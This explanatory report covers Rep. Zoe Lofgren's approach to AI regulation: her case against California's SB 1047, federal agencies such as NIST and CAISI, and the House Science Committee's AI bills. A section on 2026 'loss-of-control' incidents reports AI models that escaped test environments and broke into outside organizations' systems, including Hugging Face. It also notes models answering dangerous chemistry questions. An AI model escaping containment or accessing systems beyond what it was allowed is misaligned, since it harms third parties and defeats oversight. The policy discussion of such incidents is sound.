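# Zoe Lofgren's views on federal AI policy and evidence-based regulation

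## Zoe Lofgren, the House science committee and the federal AI agencies

Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose, California, has served in the United States House of Representatives since 1995. Her district includes part of Silicon Valley. Since 2023 she has been the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which oversees the federal agencies that do most of the government's civilian work on measuring and testing AI. She also sits on the House Judiciary Committee, and Votewiser's *Zoe Lofgren CA Democratic Representative* lists her on its subcommittee for courts, intellectual property, artificial intelligence and the internet.

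Lofgren holds that rules on AI should rest on evidence of harm, that Congress should write them where the national interest is large, and that the government should pay for the research and technical standards they need. She had already set out much of this view in an August 2024 letter to the speaker of the California State Assembly, which she wrote with Anna Eshoo, then a fellow House Democrat from California (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024).

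### The bid for the science committee chair

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), published a week later by the law firm K&L Gates, put the new majorities at no fewer than 250 seats in the House and 54 in the Senate. Lofgren announced the morning after the vote that she would seek to chair the science committee in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

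*Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026) contains one sentence on AI policy: "We need to build responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation." This commits her to regulation of some kind, but she doesn't name a bill, an agency or a class of AI system. Most of the announcement covers other priorities. She promised "first and foremost" to stop what she called President Trump's politicization of science, then to continue the investigations she had begun in the minority, protect federal research programs, and support quantum technology and fusion energy.

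In her interviews from the same weeks, AI is again on her agenda but behind the repair of the science agencies. Before the election, *Democrats Outline Priorities for Next Congress' House Science Committee* (Daniel, 2026) quoted her as saying that the administration had taken "a sledgehammer" to the foundation of American research. After the election, in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* (2026), she listed quantum, fusion and AI as her priorities for legislation, and acknowledged that politicization might make AI the hardest of the three to legislate on. The two goals overlap, since the agencies she wants to repair include the ones that would supply the evidence for AI rules.

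As of early December 2026, House Democrats had not announced a decision on who would chair the science committee. FedScoop described Lofgren as "poised to lead" it, and noted that she had chaired the House's administration and ethics committees but never this one. K&L Gates expected the parties to settle most committee posts informally in the ten weeks after the election and formalize them when the new Congress convenes. Solender (2026) reported in *Jeffries creates a kitchen Cabinet of close allies* on December 4 that the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was still filling his own team. By then, Jeffries had picked a new co-chair for the Steering and Policy Committee, the party body that recommends committee chairs.

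### What the science committee can and cannot do

The House Science Committee's jurisdiction includes the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's basic research, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. Its Research and Technology Subcommittee covers "emerging technology policy", explicitly including AI. The committee also has jurisdiction over the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to AIP's *House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*.

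The committee's main legislative tool in this area is the authorization bill, which creates a program or an office, sets its tasks and permits Congress to spend up to a stated sum on it. At a meeting called a markup, members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full House. In June 2026, for example, the committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give the federal AI testing center a basis in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

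Hearings are the second tool, and Lofgren and Eshoo counted fifteen between 2019 and August 2024 with AI risks as a major focus. They describe the committee's Democratic staff as mainly scientists, engineers, and legal and policy experts. The staff also advise members on bills outside the committee, and wrote Lofgren a memo on the California bill discussed in the letter.

Holding the majority matters a great deal when requesting information. A ranking member can write to an agency or a company and ask, but House rules let a committee issue subpoenas only by majority vote or through its chair, so the minority cannot issue them itself. On November 12, nine days after the election, Lofgren told agencies, companies and individuals tied to the committee's oversight to preserve all their records, as the title of House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies,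 and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026) indicates. Such a notice carries more weight when its sender expects to have subpoena power within two months. House rules also give the committee "special oversight functions" beyond its legislative jurisdiction, according to the House Science Committee's *117th Congress Oversight Plan* (2021).

The science committee can authorize a program but cannot appropriate money for it. The House and Senate appropriations committees do that, and an authorized program can wait years for funds or never get them. Even an appropriation may not guarantee that the money is spent. Lofgren accuses the administration of withholding money that Congress had told agencies to spend, and she told FedScoop that she wants future laws to be "more prescriptive on how money is spent". She is trying to use the wording of authorization bills to gain some of the control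 that the committee lacks over the budget.

The committee also cannot write liability or consumer law by itself. A bill that let injured people sue an AI developer would go to the Judiciary Committee, and one on unfair or deceptive AI products would go to Energy and Commerce. Lofgren sits on Judiciary but does not lead it, and she has no seat on Energy and Commerce (Eshoo had one when they wrote together). Any bill that a House committee approves must still pass the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and be signed by a president whose science policy Lofgren has promised to fight.

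All this pushes a science committee leader toward standards, tests, research money, training and public reporting. Lofgren can move a bill on those subjects through her own committee, but if she wanted strict liability for AI companies, she would have to persuade another committee. The many research and standards measures in her record therefore can't be read as pure conviction, because a member in her position who favored much harder rules would probably have sponsored many of them too. Her letters help separate her convictions from the effect of her committee's jurisdiction, since House rules don't limit what a member may argue for in a letter.

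### The federal institutions behind Lofgren's proposals

Most later federal work on AI builds on the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of the annual defense bill that became law on January 1, 2021. The act set up a coordinated federal AI research program with a White House office to run it, and gave NIST and the NSF specific jobs. Lofgren and Eshoo say they helped write the act and call it one of the first federal AI laws. They stress that it dealt heavily with "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use a system as well as from the system itself.

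NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, is a measurement laboratory. Its standards are mostly voluntary, and it cannot license AI products, fine their makers or take them off the market. Under the 2020 act, it published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as a guide for any organization that builds or uses AI. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern (decide who answers for risk), map (work out where a system will operate and whom it could hurt), measure (test for those harms) and manage (act on the results). It does not set an acceptable level of risk. The organization decides that, or a legislature does if it makes parts of the framework binding.

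In late 2023 the Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute, an office inside NIST that tests advanced AI models. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it would stay within NIST and continue evaluating the safety of AI systems, with more attention to their commercial potential. According to SSTI, which follows science and technology policy, the office's tasks were to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, help industry write voluntary standards, and make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators. By October 2026 the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Legislation from before that change refers to CAISI.

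FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes an example of the center's measurement work from that month. DualChem is a test of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed in partnership with the center. Experts chose questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The test is meant to show how much a model adds to what a novice already knows, and where its safeguards fail. Scale tested about 30 frontier models (those at or near the most capable level of their time). They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. More worrying, models usually answered questions even when they recognized them as potentially dangerous, and their willingness to answer did not depend on how the risks compared with the benefits. A legislator could use such a result to decide whether a rule on chemical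 risks is needed and what it should require of developers, though the result alone does not show how likely anyone is to make a weapon with a model's help.

The center is also a fragile basis for policy. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) said that the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff who reported to the White House. It was Scale, a private company, that published DualChem. Two administrations created, renamed and redirected the center by executive decision, which is the practical case for a bill like Obernolte's. A statute would make the center's tasks harder to change, though Congress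 would still have to fund the center and the president would still choose the people who oversee it.

The National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, is a shared supply of computing power, data and tools for researchers outside the companies that make large AI models. Few universities can afford the computing power to train and study such models, so those companies employ most of the people who can examine them closely. The 2020 act set up a task force to plan NAIRR, and the NSF opened a pilot in January 2024. The CREATE AI Act, a bipartisan bill, would make NAIRR permanent.

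### California's SB 1047

While federal institutions relied on voluntary guidance, California came close to adopting binding rules. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, and the legislature passed it in August 2024. It covered models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, along with some costly modified versions of them. No public model clearly exceeded those thresholds at the time. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, protect the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down fully, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The aim was to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks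 on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules. The bill also included protections for whistleblowers and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Lofgren opposed the bill, mainly because she saw too little evidence to support its central requirements. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, saying that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

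### Letters, bills and reactions as evidence of Lofgren's views

Lofgren explains her reasoning most fully in her letters and hearing statements, some of which have footnotes, but these are also advocacy. In August 2024, for example, she and Eshoo wanted the Assembly to reject a particular bill and chose their evidence to support that goal. Most of the important letters also have several signers, so a colleague or staff member may have written a given phrase.

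Lofgren's bills are better evidence of what she will spend effort on, and of what she thinks can win votes, often Republican ones, than of what she would do if she didn't need to compromise. Sponsors leave provisions out to keep allies or to keep a bill in a friendly committee, so a missing provision is weak evidence of whether Lofgren would support it. Votewiser lists the Voluntary Consumer AI Disclosure Pilot Act under her name from June 2026. Judging by its title, the bill proposes only a voluntary pilot, which could reflect a belief in trying things out first or a judgment that nothing stronger would pass.

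Lofgren has to respond within days, sometimes hours, when a governor vetoes a bill or the White House issues an order. The points she chooses to praise or attack show which of her commitments she puts first when they conflict. But her statements are short, and many respond to a president of the other party, so it can be hard to tell whether she objects to a policy or to the people carrying it out.

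## Letters and hearing statements: what evidence a rule should rest on

On August 7, 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California legislature, Lofgren wrote to its author, Scott Wiener, and urged lawmakers to shelve the bill and study it further. She signed the letter alone, so it is better evidence of her own reasoning than the ones she wrote with colleagues. She told Wiener that she rarely comments on state bills, and that she supports AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", meaning risks for which there is evidence of real harm. She called other risks hypothetical, and much of her case against the bill depends on that distinction.

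### The case against SB 1047

Lofgren (2024) wrote that AI safety research was in its infancy and that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were badly underdeveloped. She said developers had no standardized evaluation that could confirm with confidence whether a model was capable of a "critical harm". Yet the bill, as she read it, required firms to follow voluntary guidance from NIST and industry that did not exist, and made liability depend on that guidance. She concluded that these duties were premature because nobody could say whether they would protect the public.

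Lofgren had taken this view of the research before Wiener introduced his bill. On December 14, 2023, she and five other members of the science committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about the new AI Safety Institute, which was about to fund outside research. Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) lists the others as the Republican chairman, Frank Lucas; the Democrats Haley Stevens and Valerie Foushee; and the Republicans Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte, who each led a subcommittee. They complained that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism by experts, and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. They warned that good evaluations for successive generations of language models could take years to develop. They asked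 NIST to award its money openly, hold recipients to the usual federal standards of scientific quality, and brief the committee on its plans.

The 2023 letter makes it harder to dismiss Lofgren's complaint about SB 1047 as an argument of convenience, because there was no bill to defeat at the time and three Republicans agreed with her. But the six members were telling a laboratory how to spend research money. It doesn't follow that a legislature should wait for the results of that research before it imposes any duty.

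Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren on August 11. He disputed her claim that the guidance did not exist by pointing to a detailed NIST draft from July on preventing the misuse of powerful models, and to safety commitments that the largest developers had already made to the White House and in Seoul. This answers only part of her objection, because a draft on good practice gives developers something to work from but doesn't provide the standardized tests that were her main concern.

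More depends on whether the bill made NIST's guidance binding, which Wiener did not say. He wrote that the bill referred to NIST standards and industry best practice so that its framework could change with the field. He described the main duty as testing the largest models for catastrophic capabilities and taking reasonable steps against any that were found. On that description, a court could use the guidance to help decide what was reasonable, and a developer with good grounds could depart from it. The version that the legislature passed at the end of August required developers to "consider" such guidance, a much weaker demand than the one Lofgren described. Her objection would be strong against a bill that gave legal force to guidance that had not yet been written, but the final SB 1047 did not do that.

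### Documented harms and dangerous capabilities

Lofgren also thought the bill had its priorities wrong. She listed misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes (realistic fake images or video of real people), environmental effects and job losses as demonstrable risks that it largely ignored. She found little scientific evidence of advanced models being used to cause mass casualties or make weapons. She cited *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a February 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. They had found existing research insufficient to establish how much openly released models add to the dangers of older technology. That supports Lofgren's statement that there was little evidence of harm, but it does not show that the risk was small.

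Wiener rejected the word "hypothetical". He set aside the debate over whether AI threatens human existence and wrote that the bill was about new pathogens and cyberattacks that could shut down a power grid or the banking system. OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their own models, and NIST had named the same concern. Wiener also quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. SB 1047 left out other harms, but California usually handles such subjects in separate bills. About 30 AI bills were still pending that session, and Wiener listed nine, on subjects including sexual deepfakes, election deception and automated decisions.

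The list of bills answers the charge of neglect well, since a law on one danger needn't cover the rest. On catastrophic risk, though, Wiener and Lofgren counted different things as evidence, so both could be right about the facts and still disagree about the bill. Wiener relied on what models could do, or might soon be able to do, and on the judgment of people who had tested them, while Lofgren looked for harm that had already happened.

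Lofgren's list of AI risks also changed between 2023 and 2024. Lofgren (2023), in *Ranking Member Lofgren Opening Statement for Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, named misinformation and discrimination as possible risks and said that AI would create significant risks to the nation's cybersecurity. Her letter to Wiener does not include cybersecurity among the demonstrable risks, although major cyberattacks were among the harms his bill, SB 1047, was meant to prevent. Of the risks she had listed, cybersecurity would have been the hardest to reconcile with the claim that the bill was mostly about hypothetical dangers.

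### Open models and the cost of regulation

Lofgren separately objected to SB 1047's effect on open models, which other people can download and adapt. She argued that the bill would make the original developer liable when somebody else misused a model, so developers would stop releasing open models, which would hurt smaller companies that couldn't afford to train their own. She also criticized the shutdown requirement, arguing that no entrepreneur would want to build on a model that its developer could turn off at any time.

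Her main source here was a July 2024 report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). After taking public comment, the NTIA advised the government not to restrict open models yet, but to monitor them actively for emerging risks. Lofgren allowed that the dangers of releasing some models might justify the bill's precautions, but she thought the evidence in 2024 suggested otherwise, so her position could change with the evidence.

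Wiener said that Lofgren had misread the shutdown provision. He said it applied only while a model was in the developer's possession, and that a developer who had released a model openly did not have to be able to shut it down. That removes most of the problem for a startup running its own copy. A startup that pays to use a model on the developer's servers already depends on the developer for access. Wiener said less about liability for misuse by others. He said he had amended the bill several times at the request of open-source developers, but he did not explain when the maker of an open model would be liable for what someone else did with it.

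Lofgren accepted thinner evidence for economic harm than she demanded for catastrophic risk. She warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California, citing Meta's decision not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. Wiener answered that the duties would apply to any covered developer doing business in California, wherever it built its models, and that people had wrongly made the same prediction about the state's privacy law. Meta's decision shows that a company will sometimes withhold a product, but not how many would do so under SB 1047 or what that would cost. Lofgren cited no estimate of either.

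### Which duties need good measurement

Poor tests are a serious problem for some rules but hardly matter for others. Suppose a law bars the release of a model until its developer proves that it can't help anyone make a biological weapon. Two honest laboratories could test the same model with different questions and reach opposite conclusions, and a court would have no agreed way to choose between them. The law could also make things worse if people trusted a dangerous model because it had passed a bad test. Lofgren's argument is strong against a law like this.

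A law could require developers to report any case in which their model breaks into another company's computers. Somebody would have to notice the break-in, and the law would have to define it, but nobody would need a benchmark of the model's abilities. Nor would anyone need one for a duty to protect a model from theft or to let employees report dangers without losing their jobs. Lofgren supported SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its CalCompute computing cluster, so she evidently didn't think that immature science ruled out every measure. But the bill also required incident reports and security against theft. Shelving it would have delayed those duties, and she gave no reason why they should wait for better evaluations.

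A duty to test for dangerous capabilities and take reasonable precautions is a harder case. It needs some measurement, but what counts as reasonable can change as the tests improve. Courts already judge engineers and doctors this way in fields where the science is unsettled. Wiener feared that waiting for completely clear standards would mean never passing a law. But without such standards, developers can't be sure in advance what a court will accept, and the worse the tests are, the less sure they can be. This seems a good reason to start with light penalties and spend heavily on better tests, but a weaker reason to impose no duty, particularly since a test too poor to show that a model is dangerous can't show that it is safe either.

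### Severe harms with no precedent

Requiring documented harm before regulating is a problem when the first case could be a disaster. If some class of models had a 1% chance each year of causing an event that kills 10,000 people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, yet the chance of going ten years without such an event would be about 90% (0.99^10). A legislator who waited for evidence of harm would probably see none for a decade, and would learn very little from that about whether the risk was real.

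In 2024, no public model clearly exceeded SB 1047's thresholds, so the models the bill was written for had no track record. Smaller models had not caused mass casualties, but that was weak evidence about larger models with abilities the smaller ones lacked.

Lofgren's side could fairly reply that the 1% is made up. Anyone can attach a small probability to a terrible outcome, and a legislature that accepted every such number would have no way to turn down a proposal. Rules also impose burdens, some of which would fall on research that makes AI safer. So it makes sense to ask for evidence, but documented deaths can't be the only kind that counts. Tests of dangerous capabilities, accidents in controlled settings and near misses all provide evidence about a harm that hasn't happened yet. If an event would be severe and hard to reverse, it is reasonable to act on weaker evidence, especially when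 the duty is as light as filing a report.

Anyone who insists on evidence should also help gather it. Lofgren cited with approval the NTIA's advice to monitor open models while leaving them unrestricted. She has worked on gathering evidence through legislation, including bills to build evaluations and a database of AI flaws. In June 2026 the committee took up the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, one of ten bills named in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (Lofgren, 2026).

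### Present harms in the January 2026 hearing

Seventeen months after the letter to Wiener, Lofgren still argued from harms that had already occurred. On January 14, 2026, the research and technology subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about the administration's AI Action Plan. Lofgren (2026) opened *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Days earlier, it had produced thousands of nonconsensual sexual images, some of children, at the request of users on the social network X. She then cited chatbots that had encouraged people with mental health problems to kill themselves or others.

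She said the Action Plan dealt only minimally with risk, and that the administration had failed to take meaningful action even on deepfakes, which the plan did cover. In her prepared statement, she did not mention weapons or AI systems escaping human control. Her 2024 list had included deepfakes but not the danger to vulnerable users, so the list could grow as new cases came to light.

These two examples differ in how easy it is to prove harm. When a chatbot makes an illegal image, the image itself is the harm, so no one has to prove what it led to. A transcript can show what a chatbot wrote to encourage a suicidal user, but it is much harder to establish whether the person would have died anyway. Lofgren called for action without asking for that proof. She therefore seems to consider a risk demonstrable when credible cases exist, which is less evidence than a scientist would want before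 saying that chatbots raise the suicide rate.

### The loss-of-control incidents of 2026

In July 2026 two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their models had exceeded the limits set for them during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI made its disclosure on July 21, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. OpenAI's models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that develops open models and machine-learning tools. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. In both companies' cases, tests meant to measure a danger harmed outside organizations.

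On August 10, groups of other House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui wrote to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026). Twenty-nine lawmakers signed the letter to OpenAI, and 22 signed the one to Anthropic. They asked how the companies monitored their agents and what safeguards they had added, and they wanted Congress to hold hearings.

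On September 15, science committee members from both parties held a private roundtable with some of those involved: OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do. According to House Science Committee Democrats' *Press Releases* (2026), they discussed how to prevent further incidents and considered policies for governing AI. Lofgren said she was "concerned about recent loss-of-control incidents". The meeting suited her way of working because it included an outside evaluator and Hugging Face, whose systems had been compromised, as well as the two developers.

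On October 28, the Democratic leaders of House committees with jurisdiction over AI wrote to five frontier developers. They asked for information and for continuing reports to Congress, within 48 hours, of safety incidents and misalignment, meaning model behavior that developers did not intend. They wrote that there was "no question now that Congress must act", but that it needed the best available information to do so well. Lofgren leads the Democrats on one of those committees, and its Democratic staff published the announcement. Because the leaders wrote as a group, this is weaker evidence of her own thinking than the letter to Wiener.

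The 48-hour deadline was shorter than the 72 hours in SB 1047, the bill that Lofgren had asked California to shelve two years earlier. But a company could have ignored the Democrats' request without breaking any law. If the reports prove useful, it will be hard to explain why a legal duty to make them was premature in 2024.

### Applying the 2024 test to deepfakes and loss of control

The letter to Wiener contains two requirements that can be applied to any proposed rule. There should be evidence of real harm, and the rule should not depend on measurements that nobody can yet make. Both requirements are applied below to deepfakes and loss of control.

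| Risk and year | Evidence of real harm | Measurement a rule would need | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes, 2024 | Already documented | Little: the image itself is the evidence | A rule is justified |
| Deepfakes, 2026 | Thousands of images from one chatbot | Little | A rule is justified, and more urgent |
| Loss of control, 2024 | Little beyond forecasts and laboratory results | A great deal, if developers must show that a model is safe | Research and monitoring only |
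| Loss of control, 2026 | Break-ins at several outside organizations | Little for incident reports, still a great deal for proof of safety | Reporting is justified, but required proof of safety is still doubtful |

Deepfakes meet the standard in both 2024 and 2026. Loss of control fails the first requirement in 2024 but meets it in 2026, because a break-in at a real company is a documented harm even when it begins in a test. Lofgren's response to these incidents does not require a lower standard than the one she set out in 2024. The evidence changed, and she responded much as her letter implied she would. The October request also puts information before legislation.

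The July incidents showed that AI agents can escape a test and enter other people's systems, but they were not the kind of catastrophe that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Supporters of strict rules against mass-casualty events still have to reason from those cases to much worse ones, and Lofgren hasn't said how much of that reasoning she would accept. Chemical weapons would be a clearer test of her standard, because a chemistry benchmark such as DualChem can provide evidence of capability before anyone has been hurt. If Lofgren backed binding duties based on such results, she would be accepting the kind of evidence that Wiener offered her in 2024.

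## Bills: technical standards, research computing and training

The House Science Committee approved nine AI bills five weeks after Lofgren told Scott Wiener that nobody could yet measure the dangers SB 1047 addressed. Several of the bills were meant to improve how those dangers are measured, and none would have imposed obligations on AI companies. Lofgren sponsored one, co-sponsored others and negotiated the final text of another.

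### The committee's bills of September 2024

The committee approved the nine bills by voice vote on September 11, 2024, and two more AI bills on September 25. The list below follows the House Science Committee's *Science Committee Passes Nine Bills to Support the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* for the first nine bills and the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of HR 9671, HR 9710, HR 9720* for the last two.

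| Bill of 2024 | What it would have done | Counterpart among the ten bills of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act (H.R. 9197) | NIST writes guidance for small businesses that use AI | None |
| Nucleic Acid Screening for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 9194) | NIST supports standards for screening synthetic DNA and RNA | None |
| LIFT AI Act (H.R. 9211) | NSF funds AI literacy teaching in schools | LIFT AI Act |
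| Workforce for AI Trust Act (H.R. 9215) | NSF and NIST help train people to build and check trustworthy AI | Workforce for AI Trust Act |
| NSF AI Education Act (H.R. 9402) | NSF funds scholarships, fellowships and community college AI centers | NSF AI Education Act |
| Expanding AI Voices Act (H.R. 9403) | NSF builds up AI research at colleges that have little of it | None |
| CREATE AI Act (H.R. 5077) | NSF runs a permanent NAIRR | CREATE AI Act |
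| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) | NIST gets a center for AI safety testing, set up by statute | AI Security and Innovation Act |
| AI Development Practices Act (H.R. 9466) | NIST catalogs ways to describe an AI system's data, performance and risks | READ AI Models Act |
| AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9720) | NIST supports voluntary tracking of AI incidents | AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act |
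| Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act (H.R. 9671) | The Energy Department gets an AI research program | None |

Lofgren's own bill was the Workforce for AI Trust Act, introduced with the Republican chairman, Frank Lucas. It would have created fellowships for social scientists and humanities scholars to work alongside AI researchers, and required NIST to write guidance on training and professional certificates in AI risk management. In the markup transcript in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024), she argued that too few people can catch problems such as biased training data before a system is used. She said the country would need such experts "even more when we have developed the standards and regulations needed" to govern AI, so she was already expecting regulation to follow.

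Her objections that day concerned the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. She co-sponsored and voted for the bill, but said that it "significantly underfunds" the work it assigned to NIST. It authorized $10 million a year, and Lofgren said that Britain was putting ten times as much into its own institute. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, offered an amendment to remove the figure, then withdrew it. Lucas answered that $10 million was more than enough for now. He said that NIST had spent $5 million on all its AI work that year, and that removing the figure would give the agency a blank check.

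Lucas's comparison shows that the bill was generous relative to NIST's usual funding, which was low. FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills* noted that Congress had recently cut the agency's whole budget by nearly 12%. Lofgren's comparison shows only that another government had chosen to spend more, and neither she nor Lucas estimated what it costs to test a frontier model properly.

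In 2024, she also disliked the bill's new name for the institute, the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, because it could cause confusion at home and abroad. The executive branch has since renamed the office without legislation.

### NAIRR and the CREATE AI Act

The CREATE AI Act has come closer to passing than most of these bills, and it shows how Lofgren's program is supposed to work. It addresses the price of computing. At the 2024 markup, Jay Obernolte, who helped lead the bill, said that the latest version of ChatGPT had cost more than $100 million to train and that the next generation of frontier models would probably cost more than $1 billion each. No university can pay that much. Obernolte worried about losing the academic practice of publishing methods and having other institutions check the results. Lofgren added that researchers outside a handful of companies need computing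 power and data "to develop effective guardrails against harm".

In its final report, published in January 2023, the federal task force that planned NAIRR estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. About $2.25 billion of that would buy computing, data and other resources, and most of the rest would pay for an organization to run the system. The total is roughly $430 million a year, less than half of what Obernolte expected a single frontier model to cost. NAIRR on that scale could let universities test and take apart existing models, train smaller ones, and build the evaluations that Lofgren says are missing, though it would be too small for them to compete with the large developers.

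The NSF started a pilot in January 2024, which Axios (2024) reported would last two years. A researcher at an American university or nonprofit writes a short proposal describing the project and the computing it needs. If reviewers judge that the project is sound and suits the resource, the researcher gets an allocation for a fixed period on a government-funded supercomputer or a cloud service that a company has donated, and logs in remotely. Teachers can apply for classroom use in a similar way. The pilot depends on what agencies and companies choose to contribute, so a researcher can't count on the same supply the following year.

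The CREATE AI Act would make this a standing program. It would give researchers, educators and students in the United States access to data, computing, educational tools and testbeds (controlled settings for trying out AI systems), according to Congress Docket's *CREATE AI Act of 2025*. An NSF program office would oversee the program, an organization outside government would run it day to day, and a steering committee would set its direction. Under the 2023 version, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would chair that committee, according to Tech Policy Press' *CREATE AI Act of 2023*. The director is now Michael Kratsios, whom Lofgren accuses of taking over NSF money that Congress meant for other things.

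Anna Eshoo, who joined Lofgren in opposing SB 1047 in 2024, introduced the Create AI Act on July 28, 2023, with the other leaders of the House AI caucus. By the markup, 61 more members of both parties had joined them. Lofgren offered the substitute text that the committee adopted, which gave the NSF more flexibility, encouraged partnerships outside the federal government and added outreach to groups underrepresented in science. House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) lists OpenAI, Google and IBM among the bill's supporters. They had clear reasons to support it, since the bill requires nothing of them and some of the public money would probably go to companies that sell computing power.

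The Senate Commerce Committee had approved its own version in July 2024, so the bill was ready for a vote in both chambers. Supporters tried to attach it to must-pass year-end legislation, but Axios reported that the attempt failed. The bill did not become law in that Congress, and Eshoo then retired. Obernolte and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced it on March 26, 2025, as H.R. 2385, the *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (US Congress, 2025). The committee approved it 29–0 fifteen months later, on June 25, 2026, when the pilot had already run past its planned two years.

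### The ten bills of June 2026

Seven of the ten bills the committee approved that day repeated or closely resembled bills from 2024. All ten give instructions to federal agencies, and none requires a private company to test a model, report a failure or label a product. The votes and amendments below come from the House Science Committee's record of the markup.

Two bills deal with measuring and describing models. The AI Security and Innovation Act, approved 29–0, would put CAISI into law under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and have it measure the risks of advanced systems. Members added the tasks of developing standards for AI agents, which act on their own, and tracking how far AI systems can do AI research without people. The center could examine a company's model only if the company agreed.

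Funding was again an issue. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, compared with the $10 million or less that Congress appropriated for 2026. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number. Lofgren also offered and withdrew an amendment on the center's funding. The new Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that he fully supported a higher authorization. In two years, leading Republicans on the committee had come to share Lofgren's concern about underfunding, though they postponed addressing it.

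The READ AI Models Act (35–0) would have NIST run a pilot to produce templates and technical guidance for documenting AI models, so that buyers could compare them. In 2024 Lucas compared the purpose of the bill's predecessor to that of nutrition labels on food. That comparison overstates what the bill would do, because federal law requires most food companies to print those labels, while AI developers would not have to fill in NIST's template.

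The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (29–0) would set up a voluntary program to collect reports of AI vulnerabilities and failures, with common definitions and a national database. NIST already runs such a database for ordinary software. According to Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024), the 2024 version of the bill would have had NIST update that database. Lofgren described the new database as a similar one for AI flaws that threaten security or safety.

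The committee approved this bill less than a month before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Under such a program, OpenAI could have filed a standardized report, and other developers could have checked their own test environments for the same weakness. But reporting would be voluntary, so OpenAI could also have filed nothing. The database would be useful for learning how AI systems fail but poor for working out how often, because the number of reports would depend partly on how candid companies are. A developer with many entries may be more honest than its rivals without being more dangerous.

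Three bills would support AI training without placing requirements on companies. Lofgren reintroduced her Workforce for AI Trust Act (35–0), again with Lucas as co-sponsor, and members added support for independent testing of AI systems. The bill would also have NIST develop a national framework listing the tasks, knowledge and skills that AI work requires. The NSF AI Education Act (33–0) would pay for scholarships, fellowships and teacher training, and the LIFT AI Act (34–1) would pay for AI literacy lessons and materials in schools.

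The other three are narrower:

- The AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act (29–0), which Babin wrote and Lofgren co-sponsored, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines to help agencies prepare their data for training AI.
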